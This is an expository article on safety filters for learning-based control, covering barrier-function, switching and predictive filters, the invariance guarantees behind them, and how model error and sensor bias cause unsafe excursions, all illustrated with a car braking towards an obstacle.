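# Safety guarantees and safety improvement in learning-based control: why a filter reduces unsafe excursions without eliminating them

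## What a safety filter does

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls, and checks whether each command is safe. If a command passes the check, the machine receives it unchanged. If not, the filter alters or replaces it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes filters that engineers have run on a semi-trailer truck, four-legged robots, a robot arm in an industrial kitchen and a racing drone that a human pilot flew at 100 km/h. The controller can be a formula, a person or a neural network. Most of the recent interest is in neural networks, because a controller trained on data often performs very well but comes with no proof that it will keep the machine safe.

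### The machine, its commands and its controller

The state of a machine is a list of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, is enough to predict its motion. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a small car on a race track whose state has five entries: two for position, then heading, speed and turn rate. The command is whatever the controller can set directly, such as an acceleration or a motor torque, and it always has limits. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state $x$ and the present command $u$ into a rate of change of the state:

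$$\dot{x} = f(x, u)$$

A controller is then a function that takes a state and returns a command. The one upstream of the filter is the nominal controller.

The designer of a classical controller can substitute its formula for $u$ in the equation above and study how the resulting system moves. A trained network is also a formula, but nobody chose its parameters for their meaning. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) call such controllers at least partly black boxes and consider this the main obstacle to a rigorous proof. Some verification tools compute how a network maps whole sets of states, but Wang and colleagues point out that the errors in their over-approximations can build up.

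How a learned controller behaves depends on the situations it met in training. Dangerous situations are rare and expensive to record, and conditions on the road or in the factory may change after the recordings are made. Testing is a poor substitute for proof, since Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of test miles. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees of each family of learning methods. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error without a model of the dynamics.

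If a filter stops every dangerous command from a neural network, designers need to verify only the filter, which is smaller, and don't have to understand the network. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that with a perfect filter, a designer can train the controller for the task alone, and the best filtered controller will perform as well as the best controller built with the safety requirement from the start.

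### Why obeying the constraint now is not enough

A designer begins with a constraint, such as keeping a car from hitting a wall or a robot arm away from a cook. The simplest filter would block any command that breaks the constraint at the next instant. It would be close to useless because it can act too late. A car heading for a wall at motorway speed has broken no constraint when it is one metre away, but it can no longer avoid the crash.

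Wabersich and colleagues use a less obvious example, an inverted pendulum with a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod that a motor at the base has to keep upright. The constraints let it lean up to 0.3 radians to either side and limit the motor's torque to 3 newton-metres. Gravity exerts a torque of about 20 newton-metres times the sine of the angle, which exceeds the motor's limit beyond roughly 0.15 radians. A pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians therefore satisfies every constraint but will fall no matter what the motor does.

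The filter has to guard a smaller region than the constraint describes, called a safe set. Every state in a safe set satisfies the constraint, and from each one some choice of commands keeps the system in the set forever. A filter is built around one such set and is meant to hold the system there. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it under that controller. The filter can switch to a backup controller, which is meant to make the safe set forward invariant. For a car, the backup controller may simply apply full braking.

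A machine has many safe sets, and some are of little use. A robot standing clear of all obstacles is safe as long as it never moves, but Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot may not satisfy some customers. The ideal is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the machine can still stay safe. This set can have a complicated shape. In the race track example of Wang and colleagues, it shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to slow down or turn. The car cannot stay safe by parking either, because the constraint includes a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s.

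### The braking example

Hess and colleagues work through all this with a small example in which a car drives straight at an obstacle. The car's state is its distance $d$ to the obstacle and its speed $v$, its command is the acceleration $a$, and it can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It starts 8 m away at 6 m/s. The nominal controller stands in for a learned one that fails to react to the obstacle. It always commands $a = 0$, so the car coasts. Without a filter, the car hits the obstacle after 1.33 seconds, still at 6 m/s.

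Full braking from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$. At 6 m/s that is 36/10 = 3.6 m, so braking must begin at the latest 3.6 m from the obstacle. For a car moving towards the obstacle, the maximal safe set contains exactly the states with

$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{10} \ge 0$$

The function $h$ is a barrier function, which means it is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. Physically, $h$ is the clearance that would remain if the car braked as hard as it could from this moment. At the start, that clearance is 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 m.

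The formula takes the distance and subtracts an amount to account for the car's inability to stop at once. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same split for robots moving among obstacles that no formula covers. It computes the distance directly and uses a neural network only for the amount subtracted, which can never be negative. However large the network's error, the predicted safe set cannot extend into an obstacle that the robot has represented, but it can still include states from which the robot can no longer avoid hitting one.

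### Three filters on the same road

The switching filter is the oldest idea. It leaves the nominal command unchanged while $h$ is positive and switches to the backup controller when $h$ reaches zero. In the example, the car coasts for 4.4 m, which takes 0.73 seconds, and arrives at the 3.6 m mark. The filter then commands −5 m/s² until the car comes to rest 1.2 seconds later, exactly at the obstacle. $h$ stays at zero throughout the braking. No filter for this car could safely wait any longer, which is why the literature calls a switching filter on the maximal safe set "least restrictive".

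The drawback is a harsh command that sometimes switches rapidly back and forth. This switching, called chattering, happens when the backup controller moves the state slightly inside the boundary and the nominal controller promptly drives it back. The usual remedy is to keep the backup controller on for a minimum time once it has taken over, 0.01 seconds in the pendulum example. This time must be long enough to stop the chattering but not so long that the nominal controller is hardly ever in control.

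A barrier-function filter acts before the boundary. At every instant it solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{nominal}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The filter picks the command closest to the nominal one that keeps the remaining clearance $h$ from shrinking faster than a rate proportional to $h$. This limit has little effect far from danger, but at $h = 0$ it forbids any further decrease. The proof that the system stays in the safe set follows from this.

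For the car, differentiating $h$ gives $dh/dt = -v(1 + a/5)$. Hess and colleagues choose $\alpha = 2$ per second, and the condition then rearranges into an upper limit on the acceleration:

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{2h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At the start, with $h = 4.4$ and $v = 6$, the acceleration limit is +2.3 m/s². Coasting is below this limit, so the filter does nothing. The limit falls to zero when $2h = v$, that is at $h = 3$ m, when the car is 3 + 3.6 = 6.6 m from the obstacle. The filter begins to brake there, after 1.4 m of travel and 3 m earlier than the switching filter. It brakes very gently at first. The deceleration peaks at about 4 m/s², below the full 5 m/s², when the car has slowed to about 2 m/s. The car then approaches the obstacle slowly, with $h$ halving roughly every third of a second.

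The smoothness also has a drawback, since over those 3 m the filter overrides a command that was still safe. The designer uses $\alpha$ to tune how early the filter intervenes. At 6 m/s it first brakes at $3.6 + 6/\alpha$ metres. With $\alpha = 10$ that is 4.2 m, close to the switching filter's late and sudden intervention, while with $\alpha = 1$ the filter is already braking when the car sets off. When the command enters the dynamics linearly, as it does for many vehicles and robots, the optimisation is a quadratic program that a computer can solve in real time. With a single command, as here, it reduces to taking the smaller of two numbers.

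The predictive filter needs only a small, simple safe set, called the terminal set, rather than a formula for a large one. At every step, it searches for a plan that begins with a command as close as possible to the nominal one, respects all constraints on the way and ends in the terminal set. It applies the first command of that plan and searches again at the next step. The plan has to exist, but the car never has to carry it out in full.

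Hess and colleagues use a very simple terminal set, in which the car is short of the obstacle and no longer moving towards it. The filter predicts 30 steps of 0.05 seconds ahead, 1.5 seconds in all. It allows coasting as long as the car can coast for one more step and still stop in time. At 6 m/s the car covers 0.3 m per step, so the filter first corrects the command 3.8 m from the obstacle, where one more step of coasting would carry the car past the 3.6 m line. The result is very close to that of the switching filter, although the predictive filter is not given the boundary of the maximal safe set.

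The planning horizon limits the speeds the filter can certify. The car can slow by 7.5 m/s within the 1.5-second horizon, so the filter can certify any speed up to that. If the designer cut the horizon to 20 steps, the limit would drop to 5 m/s, and the filter would find no valid plan at the starting state, even though the car has more than twice the distance it needs to stop.

Model predictive shielding, a variant that Schoellig and colleagues treat as closely related, needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup controller instead of searching. The simulation starts from the state that the nominal command would lead to. If the simulated run stays within the constraints, the filter passes the command; otherwise the backup controller takes over. For the car, this means checking whether one more step of coasting followed by full braking ends short of the obstacle, which gives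 the same 3.8 m. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this method with two similar ones, Backup CBF and gatekeeper, by the set of states in which each does not override the nominal controller.

### Where the safe set comes from

The stopping-distance formula in this example is a hand-made barrier function that describes the maximal safe set exactly. For most machines, nobody can write down a formula that does this.

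Reachability analysis computes the set instead. For each state, it finds the commands that keep the system as far from failure as possible and records the smallest clearance along the way. States where this value is non-negative make up the maximal safe set. (For the braking car, the calculation gives back $h$.) The standard method does this on a grid of states, which grows quickly with the number of state variables. For their pendulum, which has two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points and needed roughly a minute on an ordinary laptop. A hundred points along each axis of the five-variable race car would make ten billion. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the result, and Derajić has done this for systems with up to 13 state variables. The dissertation calls the learned functions "barrier candidates", an accurate term because no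 one has yet proved that they are barrier functions everywhere.

An engineer can avoid the grid by designing the barrier function by hand. The engineer proposes a function, often a quadratic one, and checks that at every state in the set some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition. Wang and colleagues stress that there is no general method for finding such a function, although systematic constructions exist for certain classes of dynamics, and limits on the commands make the check harder. Safe sets designed by hand also tend to be small. On the pendulum, the quadratic barrier function of Wabersich and colleagues gave a noticeably smaller safe set than reachability did.

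A predictive filter defines the safe set only implicitly, as all the states from which the search succeeds. This moves the computation from design time to run time. In the pendulum comparison, a horizon of 20 steps gave a smooth command and a set slightly larger than the computed reachability set, which had been reduced by a small safety buffer, but the online computation grew by several orders of magnitude. A horizon of two steps needed little computation, but its filter interfered with the nominal commands more than any other in the comparison.

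At least on this pendulum, the size of the safe set mattered more than the type of filter, and the filters with the largest safe sets changed the nominal commands least. All of them changed the commands far more than an idealised filter that was given all the future nominal commands in advance, information a real filter doesn't have. The idealised filter intervened for the first 1.8 seconds and then let every command through, including several seconds of deliberately hostile ones.

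### Excursions and violations

An excursion occurs when the true state leaves the safe set, so that $h$ is below zero. This is different from a violation, which is a breach of the original constraint, here a collision.

Suppose the car is still moving at 6 m/s when it is 3 m from the obstacle. Then $h$ is −0.6 m, which is an excursion even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. If the brakes can't exceed 5 m/s², a collision will follow, but the filter can still reduce the impact speed from 6 m/s to about 2.4 m/s by braking fully over those 3 m.

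An excursion need not end in a violation if the safe set is smaller than the maximal one. Suppose the designer adds a margin of half a metre, so that $h = d - 0.5 - v^2/10$ and the filter should brake at 4.1 m. A car that begins to brake at 3.9 m has made an excursion of 0.2 m, but it still stops 0.3 m short of the obstacle. Wabersich and colleagues built a similar buffer into their reachability filter. To absorb numerical error, its safe set includes only states whose computed clearance value is at least 0.02, so a pendulum with a true value of 0.01 has left the set but can still be saved. Short planning horizons and cautious hand-made barrier functions also leave recoverable states outside the safe set.

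The safe set lies inside the constraint set, so a car that starts in the safe set must leave it before it can collide. In any series of trials that start there, at least as many runs have an excursion as have a violation, and there may be many more if the margin is generous. Excursion counts and collision counts therefore measure different things about the same filter. Both counts refer to the car's true state, but the filter computes $h$ from measurements, so it can get a positive value after the car has already passed the point where it had to brake.

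## What a safety guarantee says and what it assumes

The barrier-function filter in the braking example keeps the remaining clearance $h$ from shrinking faster than $\alpha h$. This inequality is enough to prove that the car never leaves the safe set. Small changes to the proof show how much of the guarantee remains when the model is wrong.

### The invariance theorem

Let $h$ be a continuously differentiable function of the state, and suppose that the filtered system satisfies

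$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

from time zero onwards. If $h(0) \ge 0$, then $h(t) \ge 0$ at every later time. To prove this, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\right) \ge 0$$

The product $e^{\alpha t}h$ never decreases, so it never falls below its starting value $h(0)$. Dividing by $e^{\alpha t}$ gives

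$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t} \ge 0$$

and the safe set is forward invariant. The car has $h = 3$ m when the filter begins to brake, and with $\alpha = 2$ it must still have at least $3e^{-2} = 0.41$ m one second later.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, prove a more general version, in which any increasing function that is zero at zero can replace the multiplication by $\alpha$. Their proof uses the condition only at the boundary, where $h = 0$ and the condition becomes $dh/dt \ge 0$. The result then follows from Nagumo's theorem, which states that a system can't leave a closed set if, at every boundary point, its motion points into the set or along its edge. Wang and colleagues add that $dh/dt \ge 0$ is a valid test on the boundary only if the slope of $h$ is nonzero there. For example, suppose a point moves left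 along a line at constant speed 1, and let $h = x^3$. At $x = 0$ the rate of change $-3x^2$ is zero, so the point passes the test, but it then leaves the set $x \ge 0$. The full inequality rules out this case, because $-3x^2 \ge -\alpha x^3$ is already false for small positive $x$.

*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the theorem for any controller that satisfies the condition throughout the safe set and is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in state changes the command by at most a proportional amount. Lipschitz continuity ensures that the equations of motion have a solution. The proof does not depend on how the nominal controller computes its command.

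### Six premises

The theorem is about an inequality. For a real machine to satisfy it, and for the result to amount to safety, six things have to be true:

1. The system starts in the safe set. If an engineer switches the filter on when the car is 3 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, then $h(0) = -0.6$ and the theorem does not apply.
2. The filter knows the state. It evaluates $h$ at a measured or estimated state, whereas the theorem concerns $h$ at the true one.
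3. The model is exact, or its error stays within the bound that the designer allowed for. The filter calculates $dh/dt$ from the model and has no other way of knowing it in advance.
4. The condition holds at every instant. A computer chooses a command, holds it for some milliseconds and only then checks again.
5. An admissible command always exists. In every state that the system can reach, some command within the machine's limits has to satisfy the condition.
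6. The safe set excludes all harm. The function $h$ covers the hazards that the designer thought of. A car that brakes hard and stops short of the obstacle has kept $h \ge 0$ even if the lorry behind runs into it.

If a filtered machine comes to harm, at least one of the six assumptions was false, because the theorem rules out harm when all six hold. A biased estimate, a linearised model, a slow computer, an error larger than its bound and a missing command each violate one of them.

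The guarantee for a switching filter depends on much the same assumptions. According to Wang and colleagues, the system stays safe if it starts in the set of states in which the backup controller can keep it, the filter rejects every command that fails its check, and the backup controller's own commands always pass.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) explains that, if commands had no limits, a designer could show that an admissible command always exists by checking only the states where the command doesn't affect $dh/dt$. In every other state, a large enough command would satisfy the condition. For the car, $dh/dt = -v(1 + a/5)$, so the command has no effect only at a standstill, where $h$ isn't changing. When commands are limited to 5 m/s², the designer has to check every state. Full braking gives $dh/dt = 0$, which satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set but fails to satisfy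 it anywhere outside.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Suppose the filter enforces the condition according to its model, but the true rate of change can fall short by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h - \varepsilon$$

The same multiplication by $e^{\alpha t}$ now gives $\frac{d}{dt}(e^{\alpha t}h) \ge -\varepsilon e^{\alpha t}$. Integrating from zero to $t$ and dividing by $e^{\alpha t}$, we get

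$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right)$$

A system that starts with $h(0) \ge 0$ can therefore make an excursion, but never one deeper than $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so halving the model error halves the maximum depth. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ m/s, the maximum is 0.1 m. A car that starts on the boundary can reach half of that depth after 0.35 seconds and 95% of it after 1.5 seconds.

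The depth of an excursion is limited because the filter has to make the clearance grow outside the safe set, where $h$ is negative and $-\alpha h$ is therefore positive. The required growth rate increases with depth, and at a depth of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ it cancels the error.

All this happens in a region that the original theorem did not need to cover. There, the shortfall must stay below $\varepsilon$ down to the depth $\varepsilon/\alpha$, $h$ must keep a usable slope, and the machine must have a command strong enough to make $h$ grow.

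*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives an example of what happens without the first of these. The system is $\dot{x} = -x + x^2u$, and the safe set is $x \le 2$. A controller that always commands $u = 0$ keeps the system safe and brings it back if it starts outside. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command, solving the equation shows that the state goes from $x = 2$ to infinity in 0.69 seconds. The disturbance is multiplied by $x^2$, so the shortfall grows as the state moves out and no single $\varepsilon$ covers it. Kolathaya and Ames instead command $u = -x^2$, which opposes the disturbance most strongly where it has the most effect. With the same disturbance, the state then stays below 2.25.

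The result requires $h$ to have a slope. If $h$ levels off at −1, for example, no command changes it once the state reaches the flat part, so the result can cover only errors that keep $h$ above −1.

The car fails the last requirement. When $h$ is negative, the condition requires more than 5 m/s² of braking, which exceeds the car's limit even in the model. Any maximal safe set has this problem, because by definition no command can keep a system safe once it has left the set. The $\varepsilon/\alpha$ limit is useful only if the safe set is smaller than the maximal one, so that the machine has some capacity in reserve. If the designer assumes 4 m/s² for a car that can really brake at 5, the barrier function becomes $h = d - v^2/8$. At 6 m/s, full braking then increases $h$ at 1.5 m/s.

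A designer who knows $\varepsilon$ can remove the excursion altogether by having the filter enforce a stricter condition:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting the worst error leaves $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$, so the safe set is invariant again. The stricter condition's right-hand side, $-\alpha h + \varepsilon$, equals $-\alpha(h - \varepsilon/\alpha)$, so adding a margin of $\varepsilon$ to the rate gives the same filter as shrinking the safe set by $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Either way, there must be a command that satisfies the stricter condition.

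If the true error $\varepsilon'$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the margin covers only part of it, and the excursion can be at most $(\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)/\alpha$ deep. With a margin for 0.2 m/s and a true error of 0.5 m/s, the limit is 0.15 m, compared with 0.25 m without the margin.

### Input-to-state and error-to-state safety

Control theorists call this graded property input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames define a set as input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set is forward invariant and the size of the enlargement is an increasing function of the largest disturbance. When the filter uses $\alpha h$, their larger set is exactly the one derived above. They wanted the definition because existing filters had failed in practice. In lane keeping, small sensing errors had carried cars over the edges of narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and actuation had led to collisions among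 flying robots. Engineers added buffers but had no method for working out how large they should be.

Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, trace the idea to 2006 work on controllers that approach a target without overshooting it. They also prove the converse, that every input-to-state safe system has a barrier function that demonstrates its safety. They point out that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how large the disturbance will be. The theorem relates the depth of the excursion to whatever disturbance occurs. By itself, a guarantee against all errors up to a fixed bound doesn't cover what happens when an error exceeds that bound.

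Some errors cause no excursion. Xu and colleagues distinguish disturbances that vanish as the state approaches the safe set from those that persist at its boundary. If a vanishing disturbance is small enough, the safe set stays invariant and the system returns to it from nearby states. Under a small persistent disturbance, a larger set is invariant instead. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends both results to systems in which the command affects $h$ only through a chain of intermediate quantities, as when a motor torque changes a speed and the speed changes a distance. The persistent case is the relevant one, because there is no reason to expect most model errors to vanish exactly at the boundary.

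In learning-based control, the error may also lie in the barrier function, if a network has learned it from data. *From Learning to Safety* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces error-to-state safety for this case. The paper uses discrete time and reverses the sign convention, so a state is safe if $B \le 0$. In the exact filter, some command always brings $B$ to at most $\beta$ times its current value, where $\beta < 1$. The filter evaluates commands with a function $Q$ of state and command, constructed so that the next value of $B$ is at most $\beta Q$. Once a network has learned $Q$, the filter can run without a model of the system.

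Suppose the learned version differs from $Q$ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. The filter can no longer insist on a learned value of zero or less, because there may be no such command, so He and colleagues relax the limit to $\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\varepsilon$. Then

$$B_{\text{next}} \le \beta\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\varepsilon + \varepsilon\right) = \frac{2\beta}{1-\beta}\,\varepsilon$$

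and the set where $B$ is at most this value is invariant. With $\beta = 0.9$ it extends 18 times the learning error beyond the original set. The factor $1/(1-\beta)$ plays the part that $1/\alpha$ plays in continuous time. A small $\beta$, like a large $\alpha$, lets the system approach its boundary faster but also makes the filter bring it back faster from outside, so the set grows less. If the designer tightens the original constraint by the same amount before constructing $B$, the machine never breaks the original constraint.

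He and colleagues tried a related version, in which the network learns from a safe but clumsy expert controller, on a simulated vehicle among obstacles. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and found that the required inequalities held at every training sample with $\varepsilon = 0.083$. The formula for this version, $2\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$, gives 0.18, slightly less than the 0.2 by which they had tightened the constraint. The theorem requires the inequalities to hold at every state, but He and colleagues could conclude from the samples only that the inequalities hold "with high probability". They also exclude one of their own methods, which learns $Q$ by reinforcement learning, because it corresponds to $\beta = 1$, where the formula's denominator is zero and the learning error may grow without limit.

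An earlier paper, *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023), dealt with learning errors by requiring a safe set where some command always leads from any point on the boundary to strictly inside the set. A sufficiently accurate approximation of such a set is still safe, but the 2025 method needs much less tightening.

### The car with weak brakes

Suppose that the model assumes braking of 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the car manages only 4. The nominal controller still coasts towards the obstacle at 6 m/s. The switching filter takes over at 3.6 m, where the model shows that the car can just stop, and brakes as hard as it can. The speed at the obstacle follows from

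$$v^2 = 6^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 3.6 = 7.2$$

so the car hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{7.2} = 2.7$ m/s. The guarantee has failed, since the filter was supposed to rule out any collision. But without the filter the car would have hit the obstacle at 6 m/s. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, so the filtered car arrives with 7.2/36, or 20%, of the energy.

If the model uses braking $B$ and the true braking is $b$, a fraction $1 - b/B$ of the original energy remains at impact, whatever the initial speed. Brakes that are 1% too weak leave 1% of the energy, so this car still has an impact speed of 0.6 m/s.

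The barrier-function filter with $\alpha = 2$ does better because it brakes earlier, and how much better depends on what is wrong with the brakes. If they follow every command up to 4 m/s² but cannot exceed that limit, the error hardly matters, because the filter's commands peak at about 4 m/s² and the car stops short of the obstacle. If they deliver only 80% of every command, the car slows less than the model predicts. In a numerical solution of the motion, $h$ reaches zero 0.9 m from the obstacle, with the car moving at about 3 m/s. The filter brakes fully from there, and the car hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s with 5% of its original kinetic energy.

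Increasing $\alpha$ lowers the limit $\varepsilon/\alpha$ but makes this car's crash worse, because the filter brakes later. The impact speed climbs from 1.3 m/s towards the switching filter's 2.7 m/s. The formula assumes that the filter can push back as hard as it needs to, but a car already braking fully cannot brake any harder.

Lyu and colleagues treat this kind of fault separately. Ordinary input-to-state safety covers a disturbance that adds to the command, whereas weak brakes multiply the command by a factor less than one. They construct filters that issue stronger commands, which keep the system safe even if the machine delivers only half of what the filter commands. That margin would be more than enough for brakes at 80%, but the result assumes that commands have no limits.

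The car's designer can assume the weaker brakes from the start. If the model assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s², the switching filter brakes at 4.5 m and the car stops in time. On a dry road, the filter then intervenes 0.9 m earlier than necessary. If the true deceleration is 3.5 m/s², the car still collides, at 2.1 m/s and with 12.5% of its original kinetic energy.

### A guarantee for a predictive filter

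Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, prove a corresponding theorem for predictive filters with a learned model. The true system has fixed but unknown parameters, so the filter plans with the best estimate of them and has to allow for the error in that estimate.

It does so by tightening the constraints a little more at each step of the plan, because errors build up. In units where the full constraint is 1, the tightening after $i$ steps is

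$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tightening at the first step, and $\rho$, a number below one, measures how quickly feedback can bring the system back to its planned path. In their pendulum example, Wabersich and Zeilinger use $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.99$ and a plan of 20 steps, so the constraints at the end of the plan are 38% tighter. By step 58, the formula would leave no room.

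The theorem makes three assumptions. First, there is a terminal set in which a known controller keeps the system safe forever. Second, near any planned path, some feedback controller can shrink deviations by a fixed factor at every step. Third, the designer has a description of the model error that varies smoothly with state and command and is correct at all times with probability at least $p$. Under these assumptions, every constraint tightening has a corresponding error bound. If the model errors stay below that bound and the filter finds a plan at the first step, the system respects its constraints at all times with probability at least $p$.

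The proof works because the filter always has an old plan to fall back on. If the filter found a plan at the previous step and the system has since deviated by less than the permitted error, the rest of that plan, corrected by the feedback controller, still satisfies the constraints. Each remaining step is now one place earlier in the plan, where the constraint is looser by just the amount that the deviation can use up. If the filter finds no new plan of full length, it plans over one step fewer, and so on until the system is in the terminal set. The feedback controller has to exist for the proof to hold, but nobody has to run it or write it down.

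In the example, a learning controller had to swing a pendulum upright without overshooting the top by more than 5 degrees. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts (about 30 seconds of motion) and never broke a constraint, but the unfiltered controller did. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening experimentally, using simulations with randomly sampled parameters, rather than deriving it from the constants in the theorem. The theorem shows that a suitable error size exists for each tightening, and the simulations are evidence that they had found one.

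### Worst-case, probabilistic and average guarantees

A worst-case guarantee rules out unsafe excursions as long as the error stays within a stated bound. The invariance theorem with a margin is one example. Such a guarantee needs no probabilities, but the designer has to plan for the largest error, however rare, which makes the filter more cautious.

A probabilistic guarantee permits some chance of failure, and its strength depends on what that chance refers to. Wabersich and Zeilinger require that, with probability at least $p$, all constraints hold at all times. A guarantee for each step separately is far weaker. If a filter runs 20 times a second, is right with probability 99.9% at each step, and fails independently across steps, it has only a 30% chance of getting through one minute without a failure. If the total risk is bounded by adding up the risks of the steps, 99% confidence in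 a faultless hour requires a failure probability of about one in seven million per step. Safety in expectation, which is common in reinforcement learning, is weaker still and limits only the average amount of violation.

In Wabersich and Zeilinger's setting, the machine is deterministic, and the probability expresses uncertainty about its parameters. If the error description is correct, the filter never fails, but if the true parameters lie outside the range the designer considered, it may fail on every run, and on every machine of the same design. A 95% guarantee of this sort therefore means 95% confidence in the error description, not that 5 runs in 100 go wrong.

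A long-run-average guarantee limits how often the error exceeds its bound over a long period. The filter adjusts the bound $q$ as it goes: after each miss it raises $q$ by $\eta(1 - \delta)$, and after each step without one it lowers $q$ by $\eta\delta$, where $\delta$ is the target rate and $\eta$ a step size. After $T$ steps with $M$ misses, $q$ has changed by $\eta(M - \delta T)$ in total. Therefore

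$$\frac{M}{T} = \delta + \frac{q_{\text{end}} - q_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}$$

As long as $q$ stays within some finite range, the last term goes to zero and the miss rate approaches $\delta$. This requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors, which may even change over time. Adaptive conformal inference works on this principle, and *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies it to learned filters. But the guarantee limits only the average miss rate, so a filter with a 1% miss rate can satisfy it even if all its misses fall in the few seconds when the car is near an obstacle.

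### Is a conditional guarantee a guarantee?

A sceptic will object that none of these theorems guarantees anything about a real machine. Each rules out excursions only if its premises hold, and nobody can be certain that they hold on a wet road. No crash could ever count against a theorem, because its defenders can always reply that some premise must have been false. The buyer of the machine also hears the word "guaranteed" without hearing the conditions.

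The usual reply is that the theorem makes the conditions explicit, so engineers can check them. They can measure the brakes on a wet road, log the difference between predicted and actual motion, and record each time the filter found no admissible command. Nobody can list the conditions under which an unfiltered neural network is safe, even if it has passed a million test miles.

The literature gives some support to this reply. Wabersich and colleagues state at the start of their tutorial that they assume the state is measured directly and continuously and, for the first half, that the dynamics are known, so a reader with noisy sensors knows immediately that the basic results don't apply. From their own formula, He and colleagues could tell that one of their three learning methods had no guarantee. Kolathaya and Ames could attribute the lane departures and collisions to particular faults in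 sensing and actuation, and then work out the effect of a disturbance of a given size.

An excursion can occur only if at least one of the six premises is false, so its probability is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. If each premise fails on at most one trip in a thousand, excursions occur on at most six trips in a thousand, whether or not the failures are independent.

The reply depends on checking the premises, and some are much easier to check than others. One good measurement can show whether the system started in the safe set. A bound on the model error in every state is harder to verify, because engineers can test only a finite number of states and have to infer the rest. No measurement can establish that the safe set excludes all harm, since that depends on whether the designer thought of every hazard. The sceptic is right that a guarantee with an unchecked premise should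 not reassure anyone about the machine. But the guarantee still identifies what has to be checked, and where a result like the $\varepsilon/\alpha$ limit applies, it also shows how large a safety violation a given error could cause.

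## Bias in the estimates the filter relies on

A filter calculates $h$ using a position estimated by sensors and predicts $dh/dt$ with a model fitted to data. In many recent designs, $h$ itself comes from a neural network. All three estimates contain errors, and the dangerous errors make the system look safer than it is.

### Why small errors matter

The bias of an estimate is its average error over many repetitions. The rest of the error is noise, which averages to zero. If an engineer mounts a distance sensor 0.5 m behind a car's front bumper and forgets to correct for the offset, the readings overstate the distance from the bumper to an obstacle by 0.5 m on average. Averaging a hundred independent readings would reduce the noise to a tenth but leave this bias unchanged. Delays also cause bias. If the car is approaching the obstacle at 6 m/s, a reading that is 0.08 seconds old overstates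 the distance by about 0.5 m.

A filter is sensitive to such errors because it intervenes as little as possible. The switching filter in the braking example does not change the nominal command until the estimated $h$ reaches zero. If the estimate is too high by $e$, the true $h$ is already $-e$ at that moment, which is an excursion of size $e$. A controller that keeps well away from obstacles could have the same error without an excursion.

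Noise can cause collisions as well as bias can, provided the error lasts for a whole approach. Suppose the estimated distance to the obstacle is 0.5 m too long on half of all approaches and 0.5 m too short on the other half. The bias is zero, but the car hits the obstacle whenever the estimate is too long and stops 0.5 m early on the other approaches.

### A distance misjudged by half a metre

Take the car at 6 m/s again, with brakes that deliver exactly the 5 m/s² in the model. The switching filter brakes when the estimated distance is 3.6 m. If the true distance is only 3.1 m, the speed at the obstacle follows from

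$$v^2 = 6^2 - 2 \cdot 5 \cdot 3.1 = 5$$

so the car hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{5} = 2.2$ m/s, with 14% of its original kinetic energy. In general the impact speed is $\sqrt{10e}$, whatever the initial speed, as long as the car was going faster than that to begin with. Because of the square root, even small errors have a noticeable effect. An error of 5 cm gives an impact at 0.7 m/s. Misjudging the speed is just as harmful. If the filter has the right distance but a speed estimate of 5.5 m/s, it brakes at 3.0 m and the car hits at 2.4 m/s.

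The barrier-function filter enforces its condition on $h + e$ instead of $h$. For a constant $e$, the true clearance then satisfies

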